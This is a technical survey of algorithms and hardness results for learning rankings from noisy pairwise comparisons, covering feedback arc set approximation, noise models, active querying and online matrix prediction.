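Gautam Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced this standard in 2024 for inputs with added Gaussian noise. Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, extended it to yes-or-no features by flipping each feature with a small probability σ. If extreme values of weighted sums are rare enough, their improper learner runs in time n^poly(1/(σε)), where n is the number of features. This applies to comparisons if the learner lists both items' features side by side, because a weighted difference between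 the items is a weighted sum over the combined list.

### Restricting the errors in the answers

So far, the answers could be wrong in any pattern. The opposite extreme is *random classification noise*, where some weights determine a correct answer for each pair and each answer is wrong with the same probability η < 1/2. *Massart noise* allows this probability to vary between pairs, up to η. *Tsybakov noise* allows it to approach 1/2, but only on a small share of the pairs. Each model includes the previous one as a special case, and the agnostic model includes them all.

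| Model | Probability of a wrong answer | Arbitrary pairs | Gaussian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | always η | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Massart | at most η | error of η + ε in polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Tsybakov | near 1/2 only on few pairs | at least as hard as Massart | polynomial time for fixed noise parameters |
| Agnostic | unrestricted | NP-hard to get 51% right | polynomial time only for fixed ε |

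The guarantee for Massart noise with arbitrary pairs can be weak. Suppose answers are wrong 40% of the time on a tenth of the pairs and always right on the rest. The correct weights have 4% error, but the guarantee is only 40% plus ε. Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, in *Linear Label Ranking with Bounded Noise*, note that statistical-query algorithms cannot efficiently do better in general. Tiegel mentions a later proof of a similar limit from LWE.

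Human answers are more likely to be wrong when two items are nearly equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better item wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its lead in score. This approaches 1/2 as the lead shrinks, so Massart's condition fails if the data can contain arbitrarily close pairs. Tsybakov's condition instead requires that, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of pairs whose probability of a wrong answer is at least 1/2 − t is no more than

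A·t^(α/(1−α)),

for some constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1. If the lead follows a standard normal distribution, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies this with α = 1/2 and A = 3.2. For example, the better item wins less than 51% of the time on only about 3% of the pairs.

### Predicting the true preference or the next answer

Ge and colleagues prove that learners cannot efficiently learn linear scoring rules from noisy comparisons if the noise distribution is continuous at zero, as it is in the Bradley–Terry model. The difficulty comes from close pairs. This result seems to contradict the VC dimension bound, under which about d/ε² comparisons are enough even in the agnostic case.

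Ge and colleagues' proof uses a source that always produces the same pair of items, which are so close that the better one wins with probability 1/2 + t. The learner has to find out which one is better. When t = 0.001, a majority vote needs about 680,000 answers to be right with 95% confidence. Ge and colleagues let t shrink as e^(−1/ε) and conclude that the number of answers needed grows exponentially with 1/ε. But t could be even smaller, so no sample size that depends only on d, ε and δ is enough for every source.

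The VC bound measures error in predicting the next noisy answer, whereas Ge and colleagues measure error against the noise-free preference. With only one pair and t = 0.001, predicting the better item is wrong 49.9% of the time and predicting the worse item is wrong 50.1% of the time. The difference is 0.002, so a learner with ε = 0.01 may return either. Against the noise-free preference, predicting the worse item has an error of 100%.

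The two errors have a simple relationship. Let η(x) be the probability of a wrong answer on the pair with difference x. Contradicting the true preference on this pair raises the error on the next answer from η(x) to 1 − η(x). The *excess error* on noisy answers is therefore the average of

1 − 2η(x)

over the pairs where the learner contradicts the true preference, counting the other pairs as zero. Under Massart noise this amount is at least 1 − 2η for every pair, so with η = 0.4 the error against the true preference is at most five times the excess error.

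Under Tsybakov noise, close pairs can add to the error but are rare. In the Bradley–Terry example above, at most 3.2t of the pairs have a probability of a wrong answer of 1/2 − t or more. On every other pair, a contradiction costs more than 2t. The error against the true preference is therefore at most

3.2t + (excess error)/(2t).

With the best t, this bound is about 2.5 times the square root of the excess error, so an excess error of 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 8% against the true preference.

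This means a small sample contains enough information, but it doesn't provide a fast algorithm. Ge and colleagues obtain one from an earlier result on halfspaces with Tsybakov noise. Their algorithm requires the distribution of pairs to be sufficiently spread out near the centre, without sharp concentrations, and to have few extreme values. The sample size and running time are then polynomial in d and 1/ε, with an exponent on the order of 1/α. The impossibility theorem therefore holds for sources that concentrate on near ties, but many other sources can be learned efficiently.

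In 2022, Fotakis and colleagues had already shown how to learn whole rankings under restricted noise. In their setting, x describes a situation, such as a user about to see advertisements, and each of k alternatives has a weight vector that determines its score for that user. The learner sees random users, each with a ranking in which any two alternatives are in the wrong order with probability at most η < 1/2. The sign of (w_i − w_j)·x determines whether alternative i belongs above j, so each pair of alternatives is a halfspace problem with Massart noise. When x is Gaussian, existing algorithms solve all k(k−1)/2 of these problems efficiently.

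The separate halfspaces may produce cycles for a new user. Because they give an answer for every pair of alternatives, their predictions form a complete tournament, for which there is an algorithm with approximation factor 3 that finds a ranking. If the halfspaces get a share ε of the pairs wrong on average, the true ranking violates a share ε of their answers on average, and the algorithm's ranking violates at most 3ε. The two rankings therefore disagree on at most 4ε of the pairs on average. Fotakis and colleagues also show how to combine the halfspaces into one weight vector per alternative, so that sorting the scores gives a ranking directly. For fixed η, the number of training examples grows in proportion to d/ε and, up to logarithmic factors, does not depend on the number of alternatives.

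## Good rankings in polynomial time: complete comparisons, random noise and chosen queries

When every pair of items has been compared, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a ranking that contradicts at most three times as many comparisons as the best ranking does. When some pairs may be missing, the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor, unless P = NP. Complete comparisons make the problem easier because two rankings that both fit them well cannot differ much.

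### Few violations or many

If two rankings violate C and C′ of the comparisons in a complete tournament, they disagree on at most C + C′ pairs, because one of them violates the comparison for each pair they disagree on. This bound can fail when some pairs were never compared, since two rankings can satisfy every comparison and still disagree on most of the missing pairs.

If the best ranking of 1,000 items violates only 50 of the 499,500 pairwise comparisons, a ranking within a factor of 3 of the best violates at most 150, so the two rankings disagree on at most 200 pairs. By the inequality of Diaconis and Graham, the items' displacements then add up to at most 400 places, which is less than half a place per item on average. An algorithm can therefore start from the approximate ranking and search nearby for a better one.

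Now suppose that the best ranking violates 50,000 comparisons, about a tenth of all pairs. A good approximation no longer reveals where the best ranking is, but the algorithm also has more room for error. A ranking with 500 additional violations is only 1% worse than the best. Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan published an algorithm in 1999 with this kind of *additive* guarantee. For any β > 0, it finds a ranking with at most βn² more violations than the minimum, in time on the order of

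n/β⁴ + 2^O(1/β²).

For 500 additional violations among 1,000 items, β is 0.0005. The guarantee is useless for sparse data, because if each item appears in ten comparisons, the total number of comparisons grows in proportion to n, and βn² eventually exceeds it.

The additive guarantee also makes proper agnostic learning possible when the source draws all pairs equally often and each pair always gets the same answer. After about n² ln n random comparisons, the learner has probably seen every pair. Running the additive algorithm with β = ε/2 then gives a ranking whose error is within about ε of the minimum, in polynomial time for any fixed ε. No polynomial-time proper learner can do this for arbitrary sources.

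Finding an optimal ranking of a tournament is still NP-hard. In the reduction that uses coin flips, the differences that encode the hard problem make up a vanishing share of all pairs, so an algorithm with only an additive guarantee can miss them.

### Sorting around a random pivot

Ailon, Charikar and Newman's 2005 algorithm works like QuickSort, a standard method for sorting numbers. It picks a random item as the *pivot*, places the items that beat the pivot above it and the items that lose below it, and then repeats this within each group.

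Suppose that there are five items, numbered 1 to 5, and each item beats every higher-numbered one, except that 5 beats 1. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 violates one comparison, and no ranking violates fewer because 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 5 ≻ 1 is a cycle. The algorithm's result depends only on the first pivot.

| First pivot | Items above it | Items below it | Final ranking | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
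| 2 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 |

Because 5 beat 1 in the one surprising result, pivoting on 1 places 5 at the top and pivoting on 5 places 1 at the bottom. The average is 9/5 = 1.8 violations, compared with an optimum of 1. With n items in the same pattern, the average is 3(n − 2)/n, which approaches 3 as n grows.

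Northwestern University's lecture notes *Ordering Tournaments* use this pattern to show how badly PageRank, another popular method, can do. PageRank scores an item by how often a random walk along the arrows visits it, so a win over a strong item counts for a lot. It therefore ranks the last item high for beating the first, and the number of violations grows in proportion to n.

The notes also prove that the pivot algorithm's expected number of violations is at most three times the minimum. The algorithm violates i ≻ j only when it chooses a pivot k that loses to j and beats i. The three items then form a cycle, i ≻ j ≻ k ≻ i. For each such cyclic triple t, let p_t be the probability that the algorithm picks one of t's items as a pivot while all three are still in the same group. This pivot causes exactly one violation in the triple, between the other two items. The expected number of violations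 is therefore the sum of p_t over all cyclic triples.

We can compare this with the best ranking because each item of the triple is equally likely to be that pivot. The triple t therefore causes the algorithm to violate any given comparison in t with probability p_t/3. The algorithm can violate a comparison only once, so the values p_t/3 of all the cyclic triples containing a given comparison add up to at most 1. The best ranking has to violate at least one comparison in every cyclic triple. If we add up these values for each comparison it violates, we count every cyclic triple at least once, and each violation contributes at most 1. The number of comparisons the best ranking violates is therefore at least a third of the sum of p_t.

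In the example, the cyclic triples are {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 5}, and each has p_t = 3/5. These three values add up to 1.8, the average in the table.

The algorithm also uses few comparisons, on the order of n log n on average. For 1,000 items with consistent comparisons, this is about 11,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

### When several people judge each pair

If several people judge each pair, the data consist of the share w_ij of people who prefer i to j, with w_ij + w_ji = 1. Placing j above i adds w_ij to the ranking's total disagreement. The pivot algorithm can use the majority preference on each pair, but its approximation factor rises to 5.

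In *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation*, Ostovari and Zarei (2026) bring the approximation factor back to 3 by placing each item above the pivot with probability equal to the share of people who prefer it to the pivot. The previous best factor for a similarly fast algorithm was 4.

When the shares come from complete rankings, they also satisfy w_ik ≤ w_ij + w_jk, because anyone who ranks i above k must also rank i above j or j above k. Ostovari and Zarei use a sharper rule for such data. An item with share w always goes above the pivot if w is at least 2/3 and below it if w is at most 1/3. Otherwise it goes above with probability 3w − 1, so a share of 60% gives a probability of 80%. This rule lowers the factor to 5/3. Returning the ranking of one randomly chosen judge already has an expected factor of 2, because the best ranking is on average as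 close to that judge as to the others.

Linear programming gives better approximation factors, currently 2.127 for shares that need not come from complete rankings. But the linear program has a variable for every pair of items and constraints for every triple. With 1,000 items, it has more than 300 million constraints, and Ostovari and Zarei consider solving it too slow for practical use.

### Sorting by number of wins

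Sports leagues often rank teams by how many matches they have won. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that the resulting ranking violates at most five times as many comparisons as the best possible ranking. When several judges each give a complete ranking, this method is the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

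Their proof compares each item's position with its number of losses. Number the positions from 0, so that in a consistent tournament an item's position equals its losses. In general, an item at position 7 with only 4 losses must beat at least three of the seven items above it, and each of those wins is a violation. An item with more losses than its position must lose to some item below it. The number of violations involving an item is therefore at least the difference between its position and its losses. Adding over all items counts each violation twice, so

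2 × (violations) ≥ sum of |position − losses|.

Sorting by wins minimizes the sum on the right, so this sum is at most twice the minimum number of violations for both the best ranking and the sorted one. The displacements between the two rankings therefore add up to at most four times that minimum. The number of reversed pairs is at most the total displacement, and each reversed pair adds at most one violation, so the sorted ranking has at most 1 + 4 = 5 times the minimum number of violations.

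In the five-item example, items 1 and 2 have three wins each, item 3 has two, and items 4 and 5 have one each. The best way to break the ties gives the optimal ranking, and the worst gives 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, which has three violations.

Clever tie-breaking doesn't improve the factor of 5 in general. Coppersmith and colleagues construct tournaments out of ordered blocks of 2x + 1 items. Each block is consistent, but in about x²/2 comparisons between each block and the next, the item from the later block wins. These upsets give extra losses to the best items in a block and extra wins to the worst, so that all items in the block have the same number of wins. A much smaller set of further upsets then gives the worst items slightly more wins than the best. Sorting by wins therefore reverses the order within each block, which violates about 2x² comparisons there in addition to the x²/2 between blocks.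 The total, 5x²/2, is five times the x²/2 that the best ranking violates.

### An approximation factor close to 1

In *How to Rank with Few Errors*, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007) gave a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, a family of algorithms that approximates the optimum within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε > 0 and runs in polynomial time when ε is fixed.

1. Find a ranking within a constant factor of the best, for instance by sorting by wins.
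2. Move single items to other positions for as long as a move reduces the number of violations.
3. Apply the additive algorithm to the whole list. Separately, cut the list at a random point in its middle third and apply this step to each part. Keep whichever of the two resulting rankings has fewer violations.

The additive algorithm handles lists where the best ranking has many violations. If the best ranking has few, the ranking from step 2 is close to it, so a random cut puts few items on the wrong side. But even one item on the wrong side may violate its comparisons with hundreds of others.

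The single-item moves prevent this. Suppose that item x is first in the best ranking but at position 300 in the current one. Step 2 has already tried moving x to the top of the current ranking and found no improvement, so x beats at most half of the items above it. Moving x down to position 300 in the best ranking would not improve that ranking either, so x beats at least half of the items it would pass. The two rankings have nearly the same items near the top, so x must win about half of these comparisons, and its position among these items makes little difference.

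Patrick Slater and G. G. Alway had used single-item moves as a heuristic by 1961. Starting step 2 from the ranking by wins gives the same order as their method.

The running time is on the order of

(1/ε)·n⁶ + n²·2^Õ(1/ε) + n·2^(2^Õ(1/ε)),

where Õ(·) hides logarithmic factors as well as constants. For fixed ε it is polynomial in n, but the last term is doubly exponential in 1/ε, because the scheme runs the additive algorithm with an extremely small β. For ε = 0.1, the formula that Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy use gives β ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹². The permitted error, βn², is then less than one violation for any list of fewer than 10⁵⁵ items, so the additive algorithm would have to find the exact optimum. Its running time would include 2 raised to a power on the order of 10²²². The scheme proves that tournaments are easier to approximate than sparse comparisons, but it isn't a practical way to rank anything.

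### When errors are random

So far, the violations could follow any pattern. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) instead assumes that a true order exists and that each answer is correct with probability 1/2 + λ, independently of the others. Each pair can be compared only once.

If the learner could repeat a comparison and get a fresh answer each time, it could use any standard sorting method and decide each comparison by majority vote. With about log n repetitions per comparison, all the votes would be correct with high probability. Without repetition, no method can recover the true order exactly. The answer for two neighbouring items may be wrong, and comparisons with other items cannot show which of the two is better, because both rank above and below the same items.

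The best substitute for the true order is the ranking that makes the observed answers most probable. A ranking that violates v of the N answers gives them probability

(1/2 + λ)^(N−v) · (1/2 − λ)^v,

which is largest when v is smallest. So the most likely order is the one that solves minimum feedback arc set on the tournament, which is NP-hard for arbitrary answers.

For random answers, Braverman and Mossel prove that every best-fitting ranking is close to the true order. With high probability, the items' distances from their true positions add up to at most a constant times n, and no item is more than a constant times log n places away. The constants depend on λ.

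A ranking that reverses k pairs of the true order fits the data at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the answers on those k pairs are wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−2λ²k). If 80% of answers are right, so that λ = 0.3, and k is 100, the probability is below 2 in 100 million. Relatively few rankings are near the true order. The number with a total displacement of at most cn grows only exponentially in n, much more slowly than n!, the total number of rankings. For a large enough c, the probabilities for all rankings beyond that distance have a small sum, so it is unlikely that any of them fits best.

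The bound on individual items uses a similar idea. If an item moves m places and its neighbours stay in place, about half of its m comparisons with the items it passes must be wrong. This is very unlikely once m is a large multiple of log n. The neighbours could move too, but Braverman and Mossel show that enough of them would have to move far to make the total displacement in that part of the list too large.

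This closeness makes it possible to find the best ranking exactly. The algorithm adds items one at a time to the best ranking of those it has already seen. Before and after each addition, the best ranking is close to the true order, so no item has to move more than k places, where k is on the order of log n. To find the new best ranking, the algorithm splits the list into halves, quarters and so on. Most of the items in each part are known in advance, because only items within k places of a boundary can cross it. At most 2^(4k) sets of items can therefore occupy a given part. The algorithm finds the best order for every possible set in the smallest parts, then combines these orders to cover larger parts, in total time on the order of n·k²·2^(6k). If k = c·log₂ n, then 2^(6k) = n^(6c), so the total time is polynomial in n.

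However, the power of n in the running time can be very large. Braverman and Mossel's theorem for this model bounds it by a constant times 1/λ⁴, and 1/λ⁴ is 10,000 when 60% of the answers are right. But a version of their algorithm needs only on the order of n log n answers.

Sorting by wins does not find the best ranking here. With 1,000 items and 80% correct answers, the standard deviation of an item's wins is about 13, but moving up one place adds only 0.6 expected wins. An item can therefore easily land 20 places from its true position. Braverman and Mossel note that the sorted ranking has on the order of n^1.5 more violations than the true order. The true order violates a constant share of all n²/2 pairs (about 99,900 in this example), so the approximation factor of sorting by wins approaches 1 as n grows, even though individual items can be far out of place.

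The same approach works when judges submit complete rankings with random errors. In Mallows' model, the probability of a judge's ranking is proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the number of pairs it reverses from the true order and β > 0 measures the judge's accuracy. Averaging each item's position over r judges puts it within (log n)/(βr) places of its true position, up to a constant factor. The algorithm then searches nearby for the best ranking, and its running time approaches n as r grows. Rankings scattered around a common order are therefore easy to combine, although finding the best compromise among arbitrary rankings is NP-hard even when there are only four.

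The theory allows different error rates on different pairs, as long as every comparison is more likely to be right than wrong by some minimum margin. This excludes near ties, where the result is almost a coin flip. The errors must also be independent. If many people prefer longer answers regardless of quality, for example, their mistakes will all favor longer answers, and the best-fitting ranking may not be close to the true order.

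### Why uniform sampling fails

A list of n items has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so comparing them all becomes impractical as the list grows. Ailon considers a learner that may choose which pairs to ask about, with no assumption about the pattern of errors. The answers are fixed in advance, so repeating a question gives the same answer. The learner aims to find a ranking that disagrees with at most 1 + ε times as many of the full set of answers as the best possible ranking does, without asking about every pair.

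The simplest approach is to ask about random pairs and find the best ranking for the sample. By the VC dimension bound, keeping the number of additional violations below μn² takes on the order of n log n/μ² comparisons. This is good enough if the best ranking violates a sizeable share of all pairs, but not if it is nearly perfect. Suppose that the best ranking of 1,000 items violates 1,000 comparisons and the learner can accept 100 more, which is 0.02% of all pairs. Even without the logarithmic factor, and with a hidden constant of 1, the bound gives about 100 billion comparisons, far more than the 499,500 pairs that exist.

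Uniform sampling fails here even if the bound is loose. Suppose the answers are perfectly consistent, so the best ranking violates none of them. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbouring items is better. A learner that samples half of all pairs at random misses this comparison for about 500 of the 999 neighbouring pairs. It has to guess many of these orders and will probably get some wrong. A learner that chooses its questions can use merge sort, which orders all 1,000 items with fewer than 9,000 comparisons.

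The pivot algorithm also chooses its comparisons and tolerates inconsistent answers, but it guarantees only an approximation factor of 3. To get a factor closer to 1, Ailon uses random sampling only where an additive error is harmless.

### Dividing the items into blocks

Ailon's method divides the items into an ordered list of blocks, where every item in an earlier block ranks above every item in a later one. A block is *small* if it has at most log n/log log n items, which is about five for a million items, and *big* otherwise. The division is *ε-good* if it meets two conditions:

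- *Local chaos*: any ranking violates at least an ε² share of all the pairs that lie inside big blocks.
- *Approximate optimality*: the best ranking that respects the order of the blocks has at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of violations.

In the running example, the blocks are {A, B, C} and {D}. Every ranking violates at least one of the three comparisons in the first block, and placing D last adds no violations.

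Given an ε-good division, the learner doesn't need to ask about pairs from different blocks, because the order of the blocks already determines how the ranking orders those pairs. In small blocks, the learner asks about every pair and tries every order. This adds fewer than n log n questions in total, and a block of log n/log log n items has at most about n possible orders.

The learner samples pairs at random inside the big blocks. Because of the local chaos, any ranking violates at least an ε² share of all pairs inside these blocks, so an additive error of an ε³ share is at most ε times the minimum number of violations. The VC bound requires on the order of n log n/ε⁶ samples for this accuracy. Among the rankings that respect the blocks, the one that best fits the collected answers then violates at most 1 + 2ε times as many pairs as the best ranking overall.

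To find the blocks, Ailon adapts the scheme of Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy. The algorithm starts with a ranking from the pivot method and applies the following steps to the whole list.

1. If the list is small, make it a block.
2. Otherwise, sample some of its pairs to estimate what share the current ranking violates. If the share is at least on the order of ε², make the list a block.
3. Otherwise, improve the ranking by moving single items, then cut it at a random point in its middle third and repeat the procedure on both parts.

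The second step can use the current ranking because its number of violations is within a constant factor of the best ranking's, so if it has many violations, the best ranking does too.

In step 3, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy check every possible move exactly, which can require all the answers. Ailon looks only for moves that would greatly improve the ranking. For each item, the algorithm samples opponents within distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the current ranking, skipping the shortest distances. A move over 100 places changes only the item's comparisons with the 100 items it passes, so a few dozen of these can show whether the move is worthwhile. After each move, the algorithm replaces only the sampled opponents that are no longer within the right distance, so it needs few new answers.

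In the 2012 journal version, Ailon bounds the expected number of questions by O(ε⁻⁶·n·log⁵ n). This grows much more slowly than n², but ε⁻⁶ is a million when ε = 0.1. With that ε and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is smaller than the number of pairs only for lists of more than about 65 trillion items. The theorem therefore limits how fast the number of questions can grow, but leaves open how many are needed to rank a list of ordinary size.

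Ailon's result is also more about the number of questions than about computing time. The algorithm finds the blocks quickly, but the learner must then find the best ranking for sampled comparisons in the big blocks. The sampled comparisons are sparse, and ranking from sparse comparisons has no good approximation in general. Frieze and Kannan's additive algorithm could handle this step for fixed ε, because an additive error is harmless in a chaotic block, but its running time is exponential in a power of 1/ε. Ailon suggests a support vector machine instead, and shows that training it on a sample from the blocks works almost as well as training it on all the answers.

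### Estimating differences from a current ranking

Dividing the items into blocks causes a problem when the learner may use only some of the rankings. For example, no weights on the earlier accuracy and clarity features produce the order A, B, D, C. If the algorithm divides the four answers into blocks in that order, no permitted ranking respects the division.

Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra (2011), in *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications*, avoid blocks altogether. Their learner keeps a current ranking π and estimates how much better or worse every other ranking σ is. They call the estimate f(σ) a *smooth relative regret approximation* if it satisfies

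|f(σ) − (error of σ − error of π)| ≤ ε · (share of pairs on which σ and π disagree).

The estimate must be accurate for rankings close to π but may be rough for distant ones. The learner moves to the ranking with the lowest estimate, collects new answers around it, and repeats.

One round is enough to turn a constant factor into a factor near 1. Suppose that π has three times the minimum error ν. It then disagrees with the best ranking on at most a 4ν share of the pairs, so the estimate for the best ranking is off by at most 4εν. The same reasoning bounds the estimate for the ranking the learner chooses. Substituting these bounds into the proof by Ailon and colleagues gives a new error of at most

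ν · (1 + 9ε)/(1 − ε),

which is about 1.1ν for ε = 0.01.

To build the estimate, the learner samples opponents for each item at every scale of distance in the current ranking, as in Ailon's test for single moves. It queries nearly all close pairs, which uniform sampling rarely compares, and only a small share of distant ones. A small sample is enough for distant pairs because a ranking that reverses one must move at least one of its two items a long way, which changes many comparisons at once. Ailon and colleagues calculate that each round takes on the order of ε⁻³·n·log³ n queries, compared with ε⁻⁶·n·log⁵ n for the method with blocks.

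Standard active learning theory would not give this bound. In that theory, the learner usually asks only about inputs on which hypotheses close to the best one disagree. But swapping any two items in the best ranking changes the order of fewer than 2n of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, a share on the order of 1/n. So for every pair, some ranking this close to the best one reverses it, and the learner would have to ask about every pair.

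The estimate covers every ranking, so the learner can minimise it over only the rankings that some weighting of the features produces. With many features, this minimisation can be as hard as agnostic halfspace learning, no matter how few answers the learner has collected. For such cases, Ailon and colleagues show how to combine their sampling with a convex function that is easier to minimise.

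## Predicting comparisons without producing a ranking

The hardness theorems apply to learners that must return a ranking. If a learner only has to predict the next comparison, its predictions may contradict each other. This lets it run in polynomial time and still predict almost as well as the best ranking, whatever pairs come up, as long as the list of items is fixed.

### Learning each pair separately

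Researchers usually state this problem as a betting game. In each of T rounds, the learner sees two of n teams, bets on one, and then finds out which won. An adversary fixes the matches and results in advance, without restriction. The learner's *regret* is the number of bets it loses minus the number that the best ranking, chosen with hindsight, would have lost. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best ranking or falls below it.

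The simplest strategy keeps a separate tally for each pair and tends to bet on the team that has won more often, with some randomness so that the adversary cannot exploit it. If i and j meet T_ij times, the regret on those rounds is on the order of √T_ij. The total regret is largest when every pair meets equally often, which makes it on the order of √(n²T). The learner therefore needs about n²/ε² rounds to come within ε of the best ranking's error rate. Abernethy points out in *Can We Learn to Gamble Efficiently?* that this strategy can only guess when the biggest winner first meets the biggest loser, because it ignores their results against other teams.

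Another strategy keeps a weight for each of the n! rankings and lowers it whenever that ranking predicts a match wrongly. Its regret is on the order of √(T·log(n!)), or √(n log n · T), so it needs only about log n matches per team, instead of n, to make its average regret small. But with 100 teams it has to keep track of about 10¹⁵⁸ weights.

### An open problem and an attempt to prove it hard

Robert Kleinberg, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Yogeshwer Sharma asked in 2008 whether an efficient learner could compete with the best ranking, and Abernethy posed the version with pairs in 2010. A learner that keeps separate tallies can eventually compete with the best ranking without producing any ranking, so it doesn't have to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the best one. The open question was whether an efficient learner could improve on √(n²T) at all.

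Kanade and Steinke (2011), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, represented each match by the difference vector e_i − e_j, which turned competing with the best ranking into agnostic learning of homogeneous halfspaces. They used the hardness of minimum feedback arc set to prove that no efficient proper learner exists unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time.

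Kanade and Steinke could not extend this to improper learners. There are only n(n − 1) difference vectors, so an improper learner can memorise the answers from about n² examples. A hardness proof would have to show that no efficient learner can succeed with noticeably fewer. The known methods for improper halfspace learning fit polynomials and need far more examples than that, so they expected an efficient algorithm for the betting game to bring new techniques for halfspaces.

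Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Online Matrix Prediction*, found an efficient algorithm with regret on the order of

√(n log³n · T).

### A ranking as a triangular matrix

We can write a ranking as an n × n table W, where W(i, j) is 1 if i ranks above j and 0 otherwise. When the rows and columns are in ranked order, the ones fill the triangle above the diagonal. Any other ranking gives the same triangle with its rows and columns rearranged, so any property of the triangle that rearranging doesn't change holds for every ranking.

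Short vectors can generate the triangle. Each item i gets two vectors, u_i for when it comes first in a pair and v_i for when it comes second, such that u_i·v_j = W(i, j). The construction splits the ranking into a top half and a bottom half. Every item in the top half beats every item in the bottom half, so one coordinate can represent all these results. In that coordinate, u_i has a 1 if i is in the top half, and v_j has a 1 if j is in the bottom half. The construction then splits each half in the same way, using a new coordinate for each split. The ranking A, B, C, D needs three coordinates, for the splits AB|CD, A|B and C|D.

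| Item | u (when named first) | v (when named second) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| D | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

For example, u_B·v_D = 1, since B ranks above D, and u_C·v_B = 0. Exactly one split separates any two items, so the dot product is never more than 1. Each item takes part in about log₂ n splits, so for a list of 1,000 items, the squared length of its vectors is at most 10.

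To learn these vectors, the algorithm works with their dot products. A matrix is *positive semidefinite* if its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors with one another. Let P be the matrix of dot products for the combined list of all the u's and v's, and let N be the same matrix with every dot product of a u and a v replaced by zero. N is also positive semidefinite, because moving the u's and v's into perpendicular spaces makes those products zero and leaves the others unchanged. Subtracting N from P leaves only the products u_i·v_j, which are the entries of W. The diagonal entries of P and N are the squared lengths of the vectors, so each is at most on the order of log n, and their sum is at most on the order of n log n.

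This is a halfspace representation with a large margin. The difference u_i·v_j − u_j·v_i is +1 if i ranks above j and −1 if it ranks below, however far apart the two items are in the list. Ordinary scores cannot give every pair the same difference. With the scores n, …, 2, 1, neighbours differ by only 1, while the score vector has a length on the order of n^1.5, which is why the perceptron's bound for free scores grew like n³. In the new representation, the difference still has size 1, but the squared lengths of the vectors are only about log n. If we fix item i and treat u_i as weights, the rule that separates the items below i from those above it has a margin on the order of 1/log n.

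### Updating the matrices after each result

The algorithm keeps estimates of P and N as two blocks of one matrix X, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Each round has four steps.

1. When i meets j, take the entry for u_i and v_j in the first block and subtract the corresponding entry in the second. Bet on i with this probability.
2. After the result, form a loss matrix L. It is zero except at the entries that produced the prediction and their mirror images, where its signs are chosen so that subtracting L moves the prediction towards the result.
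3. Replace X with exp(log X − ηL), where exp and log are the matrix versions of the exponential and logarithm, and η is a small step size.
4. If the new matrix breaks the limits on its diagonal entries, on their sum or on the predictions, which must lie between 0 and 1, move to the closest matrix that respects them.

Step 3 adapts *multiplicative weights*, a standard method that multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η·loss), which subtracts η·loss from the weight's logarithm. The matrix exponential keeps X positive semidefinite. Step 4 measures closeness by quantum relative entropy, the matrix counterpart of a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

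Unlike separate tallies, this update carries information from one pair to another. If i and k have both beaten j, the update moves u_i and u_k towards v_j and therefore towards each other. A win for k over a fourth team, l, then raises the predicted chance that i beats l, even if i and l have never met.

The regret bound comes from balancing two costs. A large η makes the algorithm overreact to each result, and a small η makes it slow to leave its starting point. If β is the limit on the diagonal entries and τ is the limit on their sum, the best choice of η gives a regret of at most

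2√(β·τ·ln(4n)·T).

Since β is on the order of log n and τ is on the order of n log n, this is on the order of √(n log³n · T). One of the three logarithms comes from the lengths of the vectors, one from their sum, and one from the size of the matrix.

No algorithm, however slow, can guarantee a regret below the order of √(n log n · T). Hazan and colleagues credit this lower bound essentially to Kleinberg et al. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log n. A better choice of P and N cannot close this gap, because the vectors above are already as short as possible up to a constant factor.

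The theorem's bound on regret has large constants. For 1,000 items, β = 11 and τ = 44,000, so the bound is about 4,000√T, while a standard bound for separate tallies totals about 420√T. The matrix method has the better guarantee only above roughly 600,000 items. Each of its rounds takes on the order of n³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither bound is tight, so in practice the matrix method could become worthwhile with far fewer items.

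Later work on more general prediction games did not remove the extra logarithms for rankings. *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (Christiano, 2014) considers games in which the learner competes with the best way of giving each item one of L labels. Its algorithm replaces the entropy in the matrix method with the logarithm of a determinant, which removes the logarithmic factor when L is constant. A ranking needs a different label for each position, so L = n, and Christiano notes that the algorithm does not perform well in that case. *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning* (Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues, 2015) improves the regret bound to √(nLT), which is again √(n²T) when L = n. It also shows that a significantly better efficient algorithm for arbitrary payoffs would solve *planted clique*, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points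 in a random graph, which researchers believe is hard. An efficient learner for rankings therefore has to use their special structure, as the triangular matrix does.

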